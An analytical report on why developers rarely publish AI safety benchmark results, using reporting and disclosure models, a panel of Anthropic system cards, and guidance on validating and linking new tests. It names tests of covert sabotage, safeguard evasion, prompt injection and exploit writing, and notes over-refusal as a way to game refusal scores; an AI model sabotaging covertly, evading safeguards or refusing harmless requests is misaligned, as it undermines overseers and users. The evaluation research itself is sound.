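Here v is the value of the result on its own, for example in reassuring customers. Each comparable score from a rival adds c, and n is the number of rivals that have reported one. The downside f includes the work of running the test and the risk to the developer's reputation.

If v = 2, c = 1 and f = 6, in arbitrary units, the first developer to report would gain 2 at a cost of 6, so none has a reason to go first. Once four developers have reported, a fifth would gain 2 + 4 = 6, which covers the cost, so it would report too. If all seven developers in Stanford HAI's tables reported the test, each would have six rivals to compare with and would gain 8 at a cost of 6, leaving them all better off. The most widely reported responsible-AI test in the table has at most two results, so with these values it would be worth no more than 4 to the next developer.

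Because developers have different costs, the outcome can depend heavily on a single company. Suppose the seven have costs of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The first reports the test even if no rival does, which makes it worthwhile for the second, and so on until all seven have reported it. If the first developer's cost is 3 instead of 2, nobody reports the test. One safety test could therefore be reported by all seven developers and an equally good one by none, because of a small difference in one company's cost.

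The model also shows how a better test can go unreported even when an older one isn't crowding it out. An old test with v = 2 and five existing reports is worth 7 to the next developer, while a newer, more informative test with v = 4 and no reports is worth only 4. If each costs 6, the developer reports only the old one. Withdrawing the old test would not get the new one reported, because the new one would still be worth less than it costs.

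An old test can crowd out a new one only if the two are connected in some way. For example, the new test might be worth 6 on its own, enough to justify reporting it, but only 4 if readers feel that the old test has already answered most of the question. Running the old test could also leave staff less time for the new one. In either case, developers would be more likely to report the new test if the old one disappeared.

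Nobody appears to have measured v, c or f for a real safety test. The interviews suggest that v is often low and f high, and the disagreements between testers suggest that c is smaller than it looks. For the claim about popularity, c matters most, because past use enters the formula only through c × n. If c is close to zero, a test with many reports has no advantage over a new one, and both will go unreported unless v is at least f. Stanford HAI's second table is consistent with this, since well-known safety tests are reported almost as rarely as any test could be.

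### When the developer expects a bad score

Suppose running the test contributes 2 to f and the rest is the expected damage from a poor result. A developer confident of a good score might put this damage at 1, so its f is 3 and it needs only one rival to have reported. A developer that expects a poor score might put the damage at 8, so its f is 10 and it would need eight rivals to have reported, but it has only six.

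Comparison can also harm a developer with a bad score. Each additional rival score helps the developer that comes top but makes the one that comes last look worse, so c is negative for the developer in last place. If c = −1 and v = 2, the value of reporting falls from 2 when no rivals have reported to −1 when three have. Wider use of the test then makes this developer less likely to report it. It would prefer a test that nobody else reports, which is easiest to arrange if it builds the test itself.

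This could be one reason why developers compare safety results with those of their own earlier models. A more innocent reason is that a company knows exactly how it tested its previous model but may not know how a rival tested theirs. Even these comparisons need care. In the change log for the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI (2026) recorded two changes made less than three weeks after the model's release. It corrected the HealthBench scores because of an error in the test's configuration, and it updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions.

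If developers mostly publish the results they like, the published scores make models look safer than they are. The scores also make a new test look less widely used than it is.

It is less obvious which scores are embarrassing on tests of dangerous capabilities. A high score on a hacking test shows that a model could help criminals, but also that it is good at a skill many customers will pay for. OpenAI described Astra as "a significant step up in cyber capabilities" in the same document where it announced that the model had reached the company's Critical risk level. Reporting such a test may therefore have a higher v than reporting how often jailbreaks succeed. This might explain why most of the outside tests in the September cards concern software flaws, though two cards are too few to establish a pattern.

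### What silence reveals

A well-known economic argument implies that developers should not be able to hide bad scores. Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, developed it independently in 1981. If sellers know the quality of their product and can prove it to buyers, but cannot lie about it, sceptical buyers will assume the worst of a seller who says nothing.

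Suppose five developers have scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a safety test, and readers know the scores but not which developer got which. If nobody publishes, readers assume that each model has the average score of 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. The remaining three average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. The last two average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes. Only the developer with 10 stays silent, and readers can work out its score.

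A cost of publishing stops this process early. If scores are evenly spread between 0 and 100 and publishing costs the equivalent of 10 points, every developer with a score below 20 stays silent. A developer that scores exactly 20 gets 20 − 10 = 10 from publishing, which equals the average score of the silent developers. Readers can infer that a silent developer scored below 20, but they can no longer tell whether it scored 5 or 15.

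The argument works much less well if readers do not know whether a developer ran the test. A silent developer with a bad score then looks the same as one with no score. Let q be the probability that a developer ran the test, and suppose that untested models are no better or worse than tested ones. Developers publish only if their score is above the average that readers expect from a silent one. As a fraction of the maximum score, that cut-off is

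(√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q.

Developers hide any score below about 41 out of 100 if q is 0.5, and any score below about 24 if q is 0.9. The cut-off falls to zero only as q approaches 1, as Grossman and Milgrom's argument predicts. For most new safety tests, q is probably low, since outsiders have little reason to think that a particular developer has run them.

The number of tests developers can choose from also matters. If a model's scores on 20 safety tests are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 100, its true average is 50, but a developer that publishes only the best three will report an average of about 90. Readers could allow for this if they knew about all 20 tests. In practice, there are far more tests (Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks), and readers cannot assume that every missing score was a bad one. In Stanford HAI's responsible-AI table, 58 of the 63 cells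 are empty, so one more would not make anyone suspicious.

A developer's silence about a test is more informative if someone else reveals that the test took place. SecureBio, for example, published the dates of its access to GPT-6.2 Astra and a summary of its findings. If OpenAI had said nothing about biological risks, readers would still have known that results existed and could have looked them up. An outside tester can publish this information only if its agreement with the developer allows it.

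Widespread use of a test also puts pressure on developers to report it. If six of the seven developers published a HarmBench score, readers would assume that the seventh had one too and wonder why it was missing. The omission would look worse as more rivals reported, and the pressure would fall on exactly those developers that expected to do badly. A developer that leaves out a test released last month faces no such questions, so this pressure would give established safety tests a second advantage, in addition to the value of comparison.

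## Testing whether established tests displace newer ones

If readers expect developers to report the established safety tests, developers may be less likely to include new ones in their system cards. But a new test can lack users for several other reasons, and each implies a different outcome if the established test disappeared.

### What crowding out requires

An old test can keep a new one out only if the people choosing tests have too little time, money or space to use both. The two tests also have to be substitutes, so that results from one make results from the other less valuable. A bias test and a jailbreak test may compete for the same staff time, but a developer worried about jailbreaks can't use the bias test instead. Finally, people have to choose the old test because it is already in use rather than because it is better.

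Economists who study mergers measure substitution with the diversion ratio, the share of a product's customers who switch to a particular rival when the product becomes unavailable. Suppose 100 teams report an established jailbreak test, which is then withdrawn. Of these teams, 45 stop reporting any jailbreak test, 30 switch to tests of their own, 20 switch to another established test and five to a new one. The diversion ratio for the new test is 5%, so the old test's 100 uses were displacing only five uses of the new one.

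The other 95 teams illustrate three rival explanations for why the new test lacks users. Developers may publish few shared safety results, their own tests may meet the need, or the new test may be poor or hard to run.

| Why the new test has few users | What happens if the established test disappears | What would get the new test used |
|---|---|---|
| The established test crowds it out | New tests for the same purpose gain users, and tests for other purposes do not | More time or space for testing, or the established test's removal |
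| Developers publish few shared safety results | Most of the old test's users report nothing in its place | A reason to publish, such as a rule or demand from customers |
| Developers' own tests meet the need | Users switch to in-house tests | Evidence that the in-house tests miss something |
| The new test is poor or hard to run | Users switch to other established tests | Repairs, even while the established test remains |

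The last row is the hardest to distinguish from cumulative advantage. The 20 teams that chose another established test may have done so because the new test's code did not run, or because they wanted a test with more published scores.

Stanford HAI's mostly empty table and the interviews with developers suggest that weak demand and in-house testing explain the low uptake of new tests better than crowding out does. But they show choices at only one point in time. Following the same developer through several releases can show whether it adds new tests while keeping old ones.

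### Nine months of Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic issues system cards often and gives many tests their own sections, so changes are fairly easy to follow. The table compares the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, November 2025), Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic, September 2026). It covers named safety tests that appear to exist outside the company, although Anthropic's staff may have helped build some of them. It leaves out OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147, which may not be outside tests.

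| Test | Subject | November 2025 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Bias | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| SHADE-Arena | Covert sabotage | Yes | Not named in a heading | Kept |
| Cybench | Hacking-contest problems | Yes | Yes | Dropped |
| CyberGym | Reproducing known software flaws | Yes | Yes | Dropped |
| Agent Red Teaming (Gray Swan) | Prompt injection | Yes | Yes | Dropped |
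| Indirect Prompt Injection | Prompt injection | No | No | Added |
| ExploitBench | Exploiting software flaws | No | No | Added |
| ExploitGym | Exploiting software flaws | No | No | Added |
| MASK | Honesty | No | No | Added |
| LinuxArena | Evading safeguards | No | No | Added |

Anthropic kept two of the five November tests (40%) and added five new ones, which made up 71% of the seven tests in the September card. All three dropped tests had a replacement on the same broad subject.

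These rates depend on how one counts. If the two prompt-injection benchmarks are versions of the same test, retention rises to 60% and the newcomers' share falls to 57%. The November card also had sections on a sabotage test called Subversion Strategy and on parts of two capability benchmarks, LAB-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, that Anthropic used to assess risk. None of the three has its own section in the September card, and counting them would lower retention to 25%. But the table may understate retention, because it treats a test as dropped even if it still appears under a general heading such as "automated evaluations".

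Even the highest of these retention rates implies a lot of change in nine months. However, the panel covers only one developer and ends before Anthropic's latest card. Mowshowitz's outline of that card, from November 2026, has the same broad safety sections but does not list the individual tests.

Anthropic made five additions to its system cards and only three removals, so a new test does not always have to displace an old one. It listed LinuxArena with SHADE-Arena under the same heading instead of replacing SHADE-Arena, and it removed no honesty test to make room for MASK. The cybersecurity section of its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview likewise lists Firefox 147 alongside Cybench and CyberGym.

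The other additions did coincide with removals, but this is weak evidence for crowding out, because a developer that replaces an old test with a better one would produce the same pattern. The evidence would be stronger if a good new test had long been available and Anthropic had adopted it only after removing the old one.

The panel also can't show which tests Anthropic considered and rejected. Bollwerk's *ExploitBench*, a blog post on the benchmark of that name, describes four earlier cybersecurity tests that the ExploitBench paper cites. Only CyberGym has a section in Anthropic's November or February card. The others are BountyBench, which has 40 web-application tasks and scores finding, exploiting and fixing flaws separately; CVE-Bench, on which the best agents reportedly exploited at most 13% of the tasks; and Patch-to-PoC, which uses flaws in the Linux kernel.

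Cybench may have crowded out CVE-Bench, since models apparently had plenty of room to improve on CVE-Bench when they had little left on Cybench. But Anthropic already had 15 web-hacking challenges of its own in November, so these may have met the same need. It is unclear which explanation is right without knowing whether Anthropic considered CVE-Bench and, if so, why it didn't use it.

### From Cybench to ExploitGym

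Cybench is a popular test made up of 40 problems from four "capture the flag" contests, in which hackers break into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. In November 2025 Anthropic said it used Cybench to compare Claude with other companies' models and to cover a range of skills. It had also developed challenges with expert partners that were meant to be much harder than public ones and closer to real attacks. Anthropic still kept Cybench, partly for comparability, which is the clearest evidence in the cards that comparability affects which tests a developer runs.

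Yet even the scores in Anthropic's own reports were not strictly comparable. In its November card, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82% of the Cybench tasks on a single attempt. The April card gave the same model a score of 89%, according to *Section 3*, a third-party summary of the card's cybersecurity section. One possible reason is that Anthropic left out one of the 40 tasks in November and five in April, citing infrastructure constraints both times. If the earlier score covered 39 tasks, removing four more that the model almost never solved would be enough to explain the rise.

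Cybench became saturated very quickly, and saturation is a convincing explanation for its removal. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of the tasks, given 30 attempts at each. That is a generous measure, because a model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30. But the single-attempt scores in *Section 3* are also 100%, for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. By April, Anthropic considered Cybench no longer informative enough about the most capable models.

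CyberGym is a less obvious case. It contains 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects, and a model succeeds mainly by making the faulty program crash. Opus 4.6 succeeded 66% of the time, yet Anthropic described all its current cyber tests, including CyberGym, as saturated and no longer useful for tracking progress. Under Akhtar and colleagues' definition, a score of 66% would count as saturation only if most of the remaining tasks were impossible. Anthropic may have meant that the test could no longer help answer its main question. Internal testing had already found abilities that the benchmarks did not capture.

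The tests that followed, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, measure a more dangerous skill, which is turning a flaw into a working attack. An attacker usually wants to take control of a program, not just crash it. *ExploitGym* reports that Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of the 898 flaws (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120 (13%). On ExploitBench, Anthropic's June 2026 results were 78% for Claude Mythos 5, 40% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 34% for GPT-5.5, according to the security company FireCompass. Both tests therefore left room for higher scores and separated models that Cybench might not have.

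If Cybench and CyberGym delayed these successors, the delay was about four months at most. Anthropic announced in February that it needed harder tests, still reported the two old ones in April, and was reporting ExploitBench by June. The time it takes to build and adopt a hard test explains this gap more easily than loyalty to the old ones. CyberGym had also appeared in the November card while Cybench was still informative, so Cybench did not keep it out.

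CyberGym seems to have helped ExploitGym gain attention. In a post on exploit evaluations, Anthropic describes ExploitGym as a follow-on to CyberGym by four academic institutions, with contributions from security researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Two of those companies had contributed to the test before including it in their September system cards, so their use of it is less independent than it appears. Developers with no ties to CyberGym or the companies might have found it much harder to get a new test adopted.

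Anthropic reported results for both ExploitBench and ExploitGym in September, although the two are close substitutes and, according to Bollwerk, appeared at about the same time. In this succession, at least, developers were willing to report more than one new test on the same subject.

### Refusal tests in system cards and papers

None of the three cards in the panel has a section on HarmBench or StrongREJECT. Anthropic instead measures refusals mostly with generically named sets of harmful requests, sent singly or in longer conversations. In February 2026 it added another test of its own, with harder requests, because the older measures were nearing saturation.

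This fits the explanation that internal tests fill the need. Without HarmBench, Anthropic would probably be no more likely to adopt a newer refusal test, and OpenAI's single StrongREJECT result is little evidence that StrongREJECT kept the company from using rival tests.

Research papers are more likely to show crowding out, because reviewers expect a comparison with earlier work. If ten earlier attacks have HarmBench results on the same three models, researchers with a new attack can run it on those models and compare the results. To make the same comparison on a new test, they also have to run the ten earlier attacks on each model, which adds 30 sets of results. That could easily use up the time they had for a second test.

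Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a similar burden on new methods in machine learning. An established method has years of tuning and supporting software behind it, and developers of a new method have to recreate much of this to make it comparable. Their example is neural machine translation, which existed in the 1990s but did not win on benchmarks until hardware, data and training methods had matured. They do not think benchmarks prevented its success, and note that benchmarks eventually confirmed it. The example concerns competition between methods on a test rather than between tests, but in both cases the older option benefits from work that others have already done.

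Reviewers do not always insist on a better score. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, a method for generating images, did not claim to produce better samples than existing methods. One reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. A safety paper with an important new idea may likewise be accepted with an unfamiliar test, but a paper that offers a small improvement on an existing defence depends much more on the standard comparison.

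Finding out whether researchers have moved on from HarmBench and StrongREJECT requires counting the tests used in recent papers. If most papers that adopt a newer test also report one of the old ones, the old test has served as a reference point for the newer one. If papers report only an old test, and the researchers explain that they had no time for another, that would be good evidence that established tests delay the uptake of newer ones. This count would not show which tests developers use, and system cards cannot substitute for it.

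### Whether capability benchmarks use up the testing time

The complaint that capability benchmarks take resources from safety tests needs separate evidence, because one kind of test usually can't replace the other. The two can compete only for staff, computing power or time before release.

Outside testers seem to be short of time, access to models and computing power. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, some testers got days with a model instead of weeks, as they had before. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limit. Larger cybersecurity tests were also becoming too expensive to build because they required so much computing power.

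Some tests also need expensive materials. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Cybench has 40 tasks, and a benchmark with that many unpublished flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million before anyone ran it. The flaws would also become much less useful for testing once the software's makers had fixed them and the details were public.

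None of the testers quoted by Axios blames capability benchmarks for the short testing periods, limited access and high costs. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. If he is right, cutting the number of capability benchmarks would not give outside testers more time.

Short access periods could still favour established tests over new ones. A tester with four days will prefer software that already works, and may not risk a test that could fail on the first day. But this favours whichever test the tester has already set up, which could be the tester's own and unknown to anyone else. Testers can also install a new test and try it on older models before their access begins.

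Anthropic makes many attempts at capability benchmarks. For Opus 4.6, it averaged its SWE-bench Verified results over 25 runs of 500 problems, or 12,500 attempts. It made another 1,335 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and also ran rival companies' models on that benchmark. The five Cybench tasks missing in April would have taken only 150 attempts, even at 30 each. Some attempts may need far more computing power than others, but computing power is an unlikely reason for leaving out five tasks. A more likely reason is the engineers' time needed to get them working, which capability benchmarks could plausibly use up.

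In February, Anthropic acknowledged that its staff, short of time, had relied heavily on Opus 4.6 to repair the software for the model's own evaluations and analyse the results. Anthropic did not think this had caused a significant problem, but warned that teams under pressure may accept code changes they do not fully understand. A new safety test adds more of this work than an old one, whose faults have usually been fixed.

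Page counts don't suggest that capability results are pushing safety results out of the cards. The section on capabilities grew from 22 pages in November 2025 to 40 in September 2026, and the sections on risk, safeguards, alignment and model welfare grew from 115 pages to 152. Since both grew, a fixed amount of space in the card is clearly not the constraint. Pages are a crude measure of effort, though, and safety testing might have grown faster still with more staff.

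Some benchmarks also serve as both capability and safety tests, so time spent on them is not entirely lost to safety testing. Anthropic put CyberGym in the capabilities section in November and February, and in the cybersecurity section in April. It also used 45 of the hardest SWE-bench Verified problems to judge whether a model could do autonomous research.

### The case for a few shared tests

A field with very little concentration would also have a serious problem, because developers would rarely report the same tests. Suppose two developers each report five safety tests. If both use the same five, readers can compare five results. If each chooses five at random from the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, they will share 0.12 tests on average, and about nine times out of ten they will share none. Without shared tests, readers could not tell which model was safer, even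 if all 210 tests were excellent.

The history of AI offers some support for this worry. According to Lotfi and colleagues, researchers had no shared standard for judging rival approaches until the late 1980s, and the field went through repeated cycles of hype and disappointment. Funders, particularly the US defence research agency DARPA, then encouraged common tasks with common data and automatic scoring, which made progress visible to other laboratories and to the funders themselves. Lotfi and colleagues consider this change unusually effective, and their view is more persuasive because they are critics of the dominance of benchmarks.

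Cebrian and colleagues call concentrated benchmark use a form of "coordination infrastructure". They counted more than 150 organisations that had released foundation models by the end of 2024, and roughly half of the models released in 2023 had closed or unclear terms of use. A shared test is especially useful when models come from many sources and outsiders cannot inspect them. They also warn that a rapid inflow of benchmarks can temporarily make coordination harder. This warning is an interpretation of their simulation, which tracks how concentrated benchmark use is, not how well people can compare models.

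A developer can avoid the problem by running its rivals' models on its own tests, as Anthropic did with Terminal-Bench. This gives it comparisons even if no one else adopts the test. But it can only test models it has access to, and readers have to trust it to test its competitors fairly.

Even when developers use the same test, their scores may not be comparable. Tech Jacks Solutions notes that Mythos Preview's CyberGym score covers all 1,507 tasks, while the original paper mainly used a subset of 300. The 78% ExploitBench score that Anthropic published in June is for the restricted Mythos 5. FireCompass reports that the public version, Fable 5, made no progress on offensive tasks when its safeguards were blocking them. A few tests that everyone runs the same way would be more useful than many well-known tests run with different settings.

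The benefits of sharing also depend on agreement about what the test should measure. Lotfi and colleagues argue that intelligence can be checked against facts about the world, whereas people have to decide through discussion what counts as safe or aligned. If one test becomes standard too early, people may adopt its definition without that discussion. This objection applies well to refusal and honesty tests, where people disagree about which requests a model should refuse. It is weaker for hacking tests, because an exploit either works or does not.

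So some concentration on established tests is useful, even for safety. When a new test displaces an old one, researchers lose the old scores as a basis for comparison, at least until enough models have scores on the new test. That loss is small when the old test is saturated, as Cybench was. It is largest when the old test still distinguishes between models and the new one is only slightly better, and in that case researchers may be right not to adopt the new test.

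### Data that would settle the question

Researchers could estimate the diversion ratio with an experiment. They would describe a project to safety evaluators, give them a fixed budget and ask them to choose from a list of tests. Half of the evaluators, picked at random, would see a list without the established test. Suppose 60% choose the established test when it is available, and removing it raises the share choosing a particular new test from 5% to 20%. The diversion ratio is then 15/60, or 25%. With 100 evaluators in each group, the 15-point difference would be more than three standard errors from zero. The options should include an in-house test and no test at all, since those are the main alternatives. However, people may choose differently when their own paper or product is at stake.

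Real withdrawals of established tests would provide more convincing evidence. Suppose a licensing dispute makes a popular jailbreak test unavailable, and use of new jailbreak tests rises from two a month to six. If use of new bias tests rises from two to three over the same period, general growth probably explains one of the four extra uses of jailbreak tests, and the withdrawal may explain the other three. Saturation is less suitable for this comparison, because the progress in AI that makes an old test too easy also creates demand for harder ones.

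The best evidence about developers would be a record of the tests they considered for each release, including those they never ran. It should give the hours each test took, whether the developer published the result, and the reason for leaving a test out. Reasons such as "we already report HarmBench" or "no time after the standard tests" would count as evidence of crowding out, while "we could not get the code to run" or "our own test is harder" would count against it.

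## Choosing a new safety test and giving it a first push

No developer appears to publish such a record, so people with a new safety test don't know how much the established tests are limiting its uptake when they decide whether to promote it. They should first check that the test is good, because promotion can entrench a bad test as easily as a good one.

BBQ, the bias test that Anthropic kept in its system cards from November 2025 to September 2026, shows the risk that a safety test will partly measure reasoning ability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks and compared the rankings. The ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to choose which of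 them is strong. The right answer is that there is no way to tell. A model that picks John may be biased, but it may also reason badly. BBQ has a separate bias score, but Desai and colleagues note that recent commercial releases often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result.

### Checking what the test covers

Test designers should state which risks their test covers and which it leaves out. In the review by Yu and colleagues, only 34% of the 210 safety benchmarks were explicit about this. The omission matters because 68% of the benchmarks use only single exchanges with a model. If a jailbreak test leaves out attacks spread over several messages and its designers don't say so, a developer may treat a good score as evidence of resistance to those attacks too.

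The reliance on pass/fail proportions, which 79% of the benchmarks share, is a less obvious weakness. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse about 2% of requests about self-harm and 19% of requests about violence and extremism, a ninefold difference. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying each failure rate by how common such requests are in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Self-harm accounts for 0.05% of requests there, and violence and extremism for 0.79%. This works out at one failure in about 90,000 requests for self-harm and one in about 650 for violence and extremism, a 140-fold difference. (The paper's own table has a rate for violence and extremism that is more than seven times higher, which does not follow from these inputs.)

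Even the weighted rates treat every failure as equally harmful. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those base the levels on something firmer than the authors' judgement or a language model's labels. A pass/fail test can still deserve support, but its authors should explain what a failure could lead to and how often the situation arises.

### Looking for scores that reward the wrong behaviour

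A quick way to find a bad scoring rule is to score a program that does no real work. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, did this for R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. R-Judge's main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, and its score is

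F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690.

Five of the 21 models scored less than this, although all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Averaging the accuracy on safe records with the accuracy on unsafe records would have solved the problem, because the program would then have scored only 0.5.

Tests that count refusals have a similar weakness, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Desai and colleagues found that models that scored higher on refusal tests tended to do worse on tests of over-refusal, which use harmless requests that a model should answer. A new refusal test should therefore include harmless requests or come with a second test that does.

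A safety score may also rise only because models become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a way to check for this. They put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks on a common scale, then found the weighted sum that varied most between models. They called this sum the capabilities score, and it captured about 71% of the variation. They then reversed some safety scores so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the rank correlation between each safety score and the capabilities score.

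| Safety test | What it covers | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, unambiguous questions | Bias | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Bias | −0.37 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attacks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
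| WMDP, biosecurity questions | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated closely with capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675. Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 0.40 as low. This cut-off is rough, because with only 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.68.

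How closely a safety test's scores should track capability depends on what the test is for. More capable models know more about dangerous biology, so a test of hazardous knowledge should correlate strongly with capability, as WMDP does. A high correlation is a problem when a developer presents the score as evidence of better values or safety training. BBQ includes unambiguous questions as a check on ordinary question answering, but Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind had reported results on them as a safety result. Once a test is popular, its creators can't rely on other people to follow their instructions, so it is safer to leave a misleading score out of the test.

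Small changes to a test's scoring can greatly affect how closely its results track accuracy. For example, researchers have several ways to measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. A model can improve its Brier score by getting more answers right, as well as by being better calibrated.

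Ren and colleagues recommended that developers of new safety tests report this correlation. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of models' tendency to take dangerous actions, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. This is encouraging, but user votes are an imperfect measure of capability. In the 2024 study, LMArena ratings correlated at 0.62 with the capabilities score.

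In 2026 Desai and colleagues found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour still often correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same safety concept. A safety test needs more than a low correlation with capability, since random scores would have that too. Its scores also have to agree with other evidence of the harm, such as expert judgements or records of real incidents.

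### Making the test run the same way for everyone

A test that passes these checks still has to work on other people's computers. Fewer than half of the safety benchmarks that Chu and colleagues tried did so without repairs. The simplest check is to ask someone outside the team to install the test on a clean machine, using only the written instructions, and reproduce one of the published scores. The instructions are incomplete if that person has to ask the team for help.

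Working code can still produce different scores for different people. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the exact version of each model, the date of access, the random seeds, the system prompt and the scoring instructions. Many safety tests use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If the company that runs the judge updates it, old and new scores may no longer be comparable, even though the test questions are the same. A judge with downloadable weights avoids this problem because the authors can give everyone the same copy.

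In the earlier reporting model, a developer with a total cost f of 6 needed four scores from rivals before it would report its own. Suppose getting the test to run accounts for 4 of those 6 units, and better code reduces this to 1. Then f falls to 3, and one rival's score is enough.

Better code helps much less if the developer is mainly afraid of a bad result. If the work of running the test accounts for only 1 of the 6 units, removing all of it would still leave f at 5, and the developer would still need three scores from rivals. The test's creators should therefore find out why developers are not using it before they spend months on the software.

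### Backfilling scores on existing models

Backfilling, or running a new test on models that are already available, gives the first adopter scores to compare with and doesn't require any developer's agreement. In the example with f = 6, the authors could reach the threshold by publishing scores for four rival models. If developers trust an outsider's score only half as much as one a rival reports itself, the authors would need to publish eight.

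Even one backfilled score can matter if developers are waiting for each other to report. In the earlier example, raising one company's cost from 2 to 3 stopped all seven from reporting. One backfilled score would make reporting worthwhile for that company again, and the other six would follow one by one. But backfilling won't persuade a developer that expects to rank last on the test.

A small team can afford the work if the test consists of questions and answers. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of computing on H200 chips to run 53 models on 56 benchmarks, with at most 1,000 questions per benchmark. This averages about 20 minutes per model per benchmark, though the total excludes computing for closed models, which ran on their developers' hardware. Long agent tasks would cost far more.

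Later runs can be much cheaper than the first ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used up to 192 models to estimate how difficult each question in eight safety benchmarks was and how sharply it separated safer models from less safe ones. A program can then choose each question based on the tested model's earlier answers, as some computerised school exams do. For several of the benchmarks, about ten questions were enough to estimate the full score, which cut the cost by 97–99%.

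A new test cannot use this shortcut at first, because the program needs full results from many models to identify the informative questions. The test's creators should therefore run the whole test on a varied first group of models and use the short version for models released later. Ten questions can estimate a model's overall refusal rate, but they are unlikely to reveal that it gives dangerous answers to one request in 500. A developer deciding whether to release a model would still need the full test.

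Outsiders can usually test only the public version of a model, with its filters switched on. A low score on a hacking test may therefore mean that the model lacks the skill or that a filter blocked it, and outsiders should make clear that they cannot tell which from the score.

Unusable answers also make scores uncertain. On InjecAgent, a prompt-injection test for agents, one model gave valid outputs for only 38.7% of the items. Even if it had resisted every attack in those outputs, its true resistance rate could have been anywhere from 38.7% to 100%. Wang and colleagues calculated such bounds for each model, which is better than dropping the invalid outputs.

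Before publishing, a new test's developers should try to reproduce well-known scores with the same set-up. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, a large earlier benchmarking project, on 14 benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on the other four, probably because HELM had shown the models worked examples and Desai and colleagues had not. Both figures are rough because the comparison covered only three models, but the team dropped the four benchmarks from its main analysis.

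### Linking the new test to the incumbent

Backfilling produces scores on the new test, but people will still want to know how these relate to years of scores on the old one. Evaluators can find out by running both tests on the same models and using the results to put both sets of scores on one scale, which is called linking.

The method in Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assigns a capability C to each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α to each benchmark. The expected score is

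score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D scores 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise as models become more capable. Adding the same number to every C and D doesn't change the predictions, and neither does multiplying every C and D by a number and dividing every slope by it. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by setting D = 0 and α = 1 for one benchmark.

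The same formula can link two safety tests if C stands for a model's resistance to jailbreaks and the score is the share of attacks the model resists. Suppose three models have scores on both an old test and a harder new one, and a fourth has a score only on the new one.

| Model | Score on old test | Score on new test | Estimated resistance C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 12% | 0 |
| Second | 73% | 27% | 1 |
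| Third | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Fourth | Not tested (predicted 95%) | 73% | 3 |

The old test fixes the scale, so the first three models' scores on it give their values of C. Fitting the formula to their scores on the new test gives that test a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1. The fourth model's 73% on the new test corresponds to C = 3, which implies a score of about 95% on the old test. A developer that adopts the new test can therefore compare its model with models that have only old scores. Two shared models would be enough to calculate the difficulty and slope, but a third is needed to check whether the formula fits.

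Ho and colleagues applied the method to 179 models and 38 capability benchmarks. They had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. This was enough because they kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, so the benchmarks had many models in common. The formula predicted scores better for benchmarks with more data, explaining 71% of the variation on average for those with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40.

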